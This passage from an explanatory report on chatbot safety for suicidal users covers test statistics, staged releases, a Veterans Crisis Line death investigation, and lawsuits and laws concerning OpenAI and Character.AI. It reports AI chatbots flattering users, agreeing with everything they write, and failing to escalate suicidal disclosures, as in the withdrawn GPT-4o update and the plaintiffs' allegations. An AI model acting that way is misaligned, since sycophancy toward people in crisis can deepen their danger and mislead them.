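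| Tests with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | People affected each week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 4% | 48,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 12,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 120 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But the limits are too low if the tests resemble each other. Two conversations with the same simulated user may succeed or fail together, so 300 conversations with 100 personas could provide little more information than 100 independent tests. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the upper limit after 300 tests with no detected failures rises to 1.25%, or 15,000 people a week. However, tests that deliberately use difficult cases may overstate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

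The rule also has to be applied to the right conversations. *Beyond Simulations* applies it to the 600 random conversations with Ash and gets an upper limit of 0.5% for the share of all conversations in which someone could be at risk and receive no resources. The failure rate for people at risk could be much higher, because only six of the 600 conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. With no failures in six cases, a rate of up to 39% would still be plausible. The true rate is probably much lower, but six cases are too few to establish that.

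### Releasing a new model in stages

Tests before release can't rule out rare failures, so a company should also limit how many people use a new model until the company has evidence from real use. The table gives one possible plan for a chatbot with 1.2 million suicidal users a week. The percentages and sample sizes are examples.

| Stage | Who sees the new model's replies | What the company checks | What stops the next stage |
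|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tests | Nobody outside the company | 3,000 varied conversations in the complete app, including very long ones | A reply that encourages suicide, or a worse overall result than the current model's |
| Silent trial | Nobody; the new model drafts replies while the current one answers | Clinicians compare both replies without knowing which is which, in conversations that users have agreed to share | The new model misses more dangers than the current one |
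| Small release | 1% of adult users | Clinicians read the most serious alerts and a random sample | Any confirmed serious failure, until the company understands it |
| Wider release | 10% of users, chosen at random | Changes in distress, and follow-up interviews two weeks later | More people get worse than with the current model |
| Full release | Everyone | A regular audit of random conversations | The company returns to the previous model if the same limits are passed |

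Teenagers should join only at the wider release, after separate tests with younger personas.

The small release would still reach about 12,000 suicidal users a week, enough to detect fairly modest changes. Suppose the current model fails to ask about suicide in 10% of the conversations where it should, and the new one fails in 12%. Reviewing about 3,800 such conversations for each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The statistics will be easier than finding those conversations among millions of ordinary ones.

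A company that cancelled a release after a single serious failure would probably never release anything. Even at a failure rate of 0.01%, 12,000 users would experience about one failure a week. After one failure, the company should therefore pause the expansion while clinicians check whether the current model would have made the same mistake. If it would have, keeping it would not protect users from that failure. Delay also keeps users on a worse model when the new one is better, as was the case for many of the models Transluce tested.

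The company should write down its limits before the first stage and give someone outside the product team the authority to enforce them. Before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its other tests looked good and users who tried it seemed to like it.

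## Investigating failures and answering for them

Any set of tests will miss some serious failures, and someone then has to find out what went wrong. The most detailed public account of such a failure at a text service is the VA Office of Inspector General's *A Patient’s Suicide Following Veterans Crisis Line Mismanagement and Deficient Follow-Up Actions* (2023). It concerns a veteran in their thirties who died in early 2021, within an hour of texting the Veterans Crisis Line.

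### A death after a text conversation

The veteran first wrote at 10:14 pm. About 16 minutes later, they told the counsellor that they had been about to attempt suicide and had contacted the line instead. The counsellor asked whether they had access to the means, and they said they did. Nearly 20 minutes after that, the veteran admitted they had not been "entirely honest" and described what experts later read as a suicide attempt made during the conversation, but the counsellor did not ask about it.

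The veteran also wrote about wanting to get drunk. A relative was in the house nearby, and the veteran offered to let the counsellor talk to the relative, but not yet. The counsellor suggested that the veteran move away from where they were, but never confirmed that the veteran had.

The veteran's last message came at 11:02. The counsellor kept writing until about 11:29 and then closed the conversation. According to the autopsy report, the veteran died at 11:40.

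The counsellor's notes gave a very different account, recording a safety plan involving the relative and a conversation that had ended normally. The counsellor also wrote that the veteran "had not put any plans in to action", according to *Statement of Julie Kroviak, MD* (Kroviak, 2024), which was given to a committee of Congress on the inspector general's behalf. The veteran did text the relative that evening, but the relative knew nothing about the crisis line or the actual plan, and told inspectors that they could have intervened differently if they had known.

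### What the inspectors found

The inspectors concluded that the counsellor had not properly assessed the risk or made an effective safety plan. They would also have expected the counsellor to try to move the conversation to the telephone, as the line's rules required when a person would benefit from speaking.

The counsellor did not clearly break the rules by closing the conversation. Counsellors could end a text session after 15 minutes of silence, and the inspectors accepted that doing so followed guidance if the counsellor believed the veteran was not at imminent risk and had a plan. So the rule protected people only when the counsellor had judged the danger correctly. A chatbot that treats silence as the end of a conversation has the same weakness.

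The counsellor was an experienced silent monitor who normally rated other people's conversations but was answering texts on overtime. Nobody monitored their own counselling between January 2019 and February 2022, because the line had no process for checking staff on overtime. When managers reviewed the counsellor's contacts with seven people, they found similar problems in assessing risk, involving others and keeping accurate notes.

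Managers could not check the conversation itself because the line had no process for keeping text messages, though it had offered texting since November 2011. They had been working on a technical solution since 2019. During the inspection, they adopted a temporary one by having counsellors copy and paste the texts into the record. The inspectors got the veteran's 80 messages only because the relative gave them screenshots. Without those, the main evidence would have been the counsellor's inaccurate notes.

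In February 2021 managers promised a root cause analysis, in which a team works out how an error happened and how to prevent another. They dropped the idea because they had no transcript, then started the analysis almost 11 months later, after the inspectors had contacted them. The department maintained that the line had decided independently to start it, but the inspectors disagreed.

The line's executive director had not considered a formal disclosure to the family because the policy on disclosure took effect after the death. About ten days after the death, another relative called to complain that nobody had tried to help, and asked for someone to follow up. Managers saw the notes of the call but did not act because the counsellor who took it had not filled in a complaint form. The line kept sending "caring letters", which are short supportive messages, to the veteran's home until 85 days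 after the first contact.

Before the inspectors interviewed the counsellor, the line's director of quality and training advised the counsellor to "only answer the question asked – don’t volunteer anything extra". The director also wrongly suggested that the veteran had had several head injuries. The counsellor later told inspectors about a brain injury and claimed to have learned of it from the texts, which did not mention one.

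In some of the other messages, the director was trying to comfort a distressed colleague. Staff need support after a death, but it should come from someone with no part in the investigation.

### Whether the line fixed the problems

The inspectors made 14 recommendations, 11 to the crisis line and three to the veteran's hospital. The VA Office of Inspector General has since closed all 14 as implemented, 11 of them within 11 months of publishing the report. The review of the director's conduct took until August 2025. The first recommendation, a full review of how staff had handled the veteran's contact, was the last to close, on 1 December 2025, nearly five years after the death.

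The inspectors close a recommendation when they accept evidence of a change, but the change may not have worked. The silent monitors' ratings, described earlier, are a better guide to whether it did. This conversation went wrong because the counsellor did not properly explore the person's plan and intent. By those ratings, counsellors still often failed to do this in fiscal 2024 but did much better the next year.

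A fix can also be too narrow. In April 2021, after a different case, inspectors had told the line to monitor its staff more consistently, but the later inspection found that it did not monitor staff on overtime at all. Kroviak warned Congress that dismissing such findings as "one-offs" makes it harder to learn from them. A 2020 inspection had also found a counsellor who overlooked the danger of heavy drinking.

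### How to review a serious failure

The veteran's case suggests six steps, which a chatbot company could adapt.

| Step | What a chatbot company could do |
|---|---|
| Preserve the record | Save the conversation, the model version, its hidden instructions, any stored memories and the safety software's scores as soon as someone reports a death |
| Tell the family | Give them a named contact, stop automatic messages to the account and explain what the review found |
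| Use independent reviewers | Appoint clinicians and engineers who did not build the product and do not report to those who did |
| Separate individual error from design | Find out whether the failure was a rare bad reply or something the system does often |
| Publish | Release the findings without private details or methods of suicide |
| Check the repair | Repeat similar conversations with every later model, and audit real ones |

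Engineers can rerun a chatbot's conversation, but not a human counsellor's, which helps them tell a rare error from a design fault. If the company has kept the exact system, they can restart the conversation just before the bad reply and generate, say, 200 new replies. If 40 of them repeat the mistake, the problem is in the design. If none do, the error rate at that point could still be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of three. But a replay tests only one moment, and the real failure may have been 100 messages earlier, when the chatbot began to agree with everything the user wrote.

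Lawyers may advise a company not to write down its own mistakes if a family might sue. US hospitals face the same problem, and federal law keeps some of their safety analyses out of court. Similar protection for AI companies could encourage honest reviews, but it should cover only the company's analysis. Families would still need access to the conversation and the technical records.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

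Public information about deaths linked to chatbots comes mostly from lawsuits and from families. Neither gives a neutral finding like the inspectors' report.

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which makes a company responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his confidant and therapist. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also argued that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material and could likewise have stopped dangerous conversations or flagged them for human review, but chose not to.

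OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Raine had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and had received more than 100 suggestions to seek help. Both accounts are claims by parties to a lawsuit. If the figure is right, OpenAI can argue that its safeguard worked each time, while the parents can argue that the system detected the danger more than 100 times and did nothing more.

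San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the Raine case with 11 others in February 2026, over the Raines' objection, and paused them all until another judge took charge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them using the plaintiffs' motion, which it notes is a partisan document. Five of the eight concern people who died, aged 16 to 48. The plaintiffs blame features such as lasting memory, humanlike mannerisms, flattery and constant availability.

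By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died that April, filed one of the newest. He alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark philosophical ideas unprompted, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when his son wrote about suicide.

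In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Habib adds that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias had told ChatGPT he was reading about a Stoic philosopher, and both words are common in discussions of Stoicism, so the count alone is weak evidence. A court would need to read the whole exchange to judge the allegation.

The court still has to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. If the court agrees, the families would have to prove that the company was careless, which is harder than proving that the product was defective.

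The best-known ruling so far came in a lawsuit against another company, Character.AI, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who had died in Florida. Tech Justice Law, which represents families in several of these cases, takes the May 2025 decision to mean that the model is a product and that its output is not protected speech. But the judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, not for claims about ideas in the conversations, and wrote that she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the output was speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this and several other families' cases on undisclosed terms. A settlement does not establish whether the chatbot caused a death.

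Another argument is about what OpenAI knew. In 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to halt a wrongful-death case while the state cases proceed. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. In a case over a mass shooting in Florida, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. That defence would be harder to make if a user had written explicitly about suicide many times.

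Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims, especially to parents, that its products were safe. The states cite suicides among many other harms, including bad medical and tax advice. Their case may be easier to prove than a wrongful-death claim because it depends on whether OpenAI misled the public, not on why one person died.

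The parents of Sophie Rottenberg, the 29-year-old who told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, decided against a lawsuit. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, campaigns for changes to the industry instead. Rottenberg had been writing to a "therapist" persona called Harry. NPR reports that ChatGPT recommended 988 to her, though it is unclear whether she ever contacted the line. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. In an essay for *The New York Times* in August 2025, she wrote that Harry did not kill Sophie but catered to her impulse to hide the worst.

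### Why causation is hard to establish

A transcript records what a chatbot wrote, but nobody can observe what the user would have done without the chatbot. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already suicidal, so a death after months of conversation could have followed from the illness, the conversation or both. Reiley's claim is especially hard to test because, without Harry, her daughter might have told a friend or nobody at all.

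The number of cases doesn't settle the question either. About nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If a chatbot has 1.2 billion users who die at that rate, the number of deaths among them in a year would be

1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000,

even if the chatbot had no effect at all. Thirty-three lawsuits are therefore far too few to show that it raises the risk. But if it raised the risk by just 1%, it would cause about 1,080 more deaths a year, and national statistics would be unlikely to reveal them. A 1% reduction would be equally hard to see. The people it helped through a bad night would not appear in any court file.

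Courts ask a narrower question than researchers do. In California, a family generally has to show that the company's conduct was a substantial factor in the death, but not that it was the only cause. Courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which can relieve others of liability, although there are exceptions. The most disturbing exchange in a log of thousands of pages may also sway a jury, and each side can choose which exchanges to stress.

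Reviewers can avoid much of this difficulty by first asking whether the response met a reasonable standard. The inspectors established that the counsellor had missed a disclosure and ignored a relative who was willing to help, and those findings hold whether or not the veteran would otherwise have lived. They also concluded that the failures contributed to the death, but their recommendations did not depend on that conclusion. A company can likewise fix a dangerous response without waiting for a court to decide what caused a death.

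### What the law requires of chatbot companies

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2026 that take effect in January 2027. The table compares the New York and California laws with the nearest European duty and with the rules for the Veterans Crisis Line.

| | During a crisis | After a death |
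|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide, and refer suicidal users to a crisis service | No specific duty to report or review it |
| New York | Have a protocol to detect suicidal thoughts, and refer users to a crisis service | No specific duty to report or review it |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | No specific protocol for suicidal users | Report a serious incident if the model directly or indirectly led to the death |
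| Veterans Crisis Line | Assess the risk, agree a safety plan and send help if necessary | Report the death internally and apply set criteria for an immediate review |

California also requires companies to publish their protocol. From July 2027 they must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

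The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. A company whose software wrongly flags thousands of novelists can report more referrals than one that finds the right people. The number also leaves out users the software missed. An earlier version of the bill required regular outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement. A more useful annual report would include confirmed serious failures, the results of an independent audit and the deaths the company had learned about.

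These laws do not always make clear which products they cover. California's definition includes systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT can arguably do both, though it was not designed mainly as a companion. New York's definition is narrower because it also requires the system to ask unprompted questions about emotions. A person in crisis is unlikely to know whether the chatbot they are using is covered.

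In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Such an inquiry can lead to enforcement but sets no rules for handling a crisis. California's separate law on the most powerful AI models, SB 53, requires companies to report critical safety incidents. It was written for dangers such as stolen models and loss of control, so a suicide that follows an ordinary conversation with a chatbot would not normally count.

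The European duty comes closest to a real incident-reporting system. Under a code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, a company must report a death within ten days. But the company first has to learn of the death and suspect that its model was involved, which raises the problem of causation again.

Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other, but not some that only talk to one person. The government announced in February 2026 that it would close this gap. British coroners provide another useful model. They can't decide who is legally liable, but they can send warnings to companies, which have 56 days to respond. In 2022, a coroner found that online content had contributed in a more than minimal way to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell.

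### Who can look inside

The Veterans Crisis Line has an inspector general who can demand records and interview staff, auditors who report to Congress, and committees that hold public hearings. That oversight was slow and did not prevent the failures of 2021, but it gave the public a detailed account of them, a list of required changes, and the date the inspectors accepted each change.

Not every crisis service faces this much scrutiny. Crisis Text Line is a private charity and has no inspector general, though its work for the 988 network has to meet that network's standards. So the main difference in scrutiny is between public and private organisations, not between human and AI services.

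In the United States, no comparable investigator routinely examines deaths linked to chatbots. Families may find the conversations by chance, as Rottenberg's did, or wait for the authorities. The San Francisco Focal reports that the Habibs heard nothing for three months while Lebanese investigators examined their son's devices. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, but it takes years and may end in a confidential settlement.

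A small public body could do this work sooner. It could take reports from families, doctors and companies, order a company to preserve the conversation and the model, and publish what went wrong without deciding who should pay. With the family's permission, it could begin with the deaths of people who had told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts in the previous month. It should also examine some cases where the user survived, because survivors can explain which replies helped and which made things worse.
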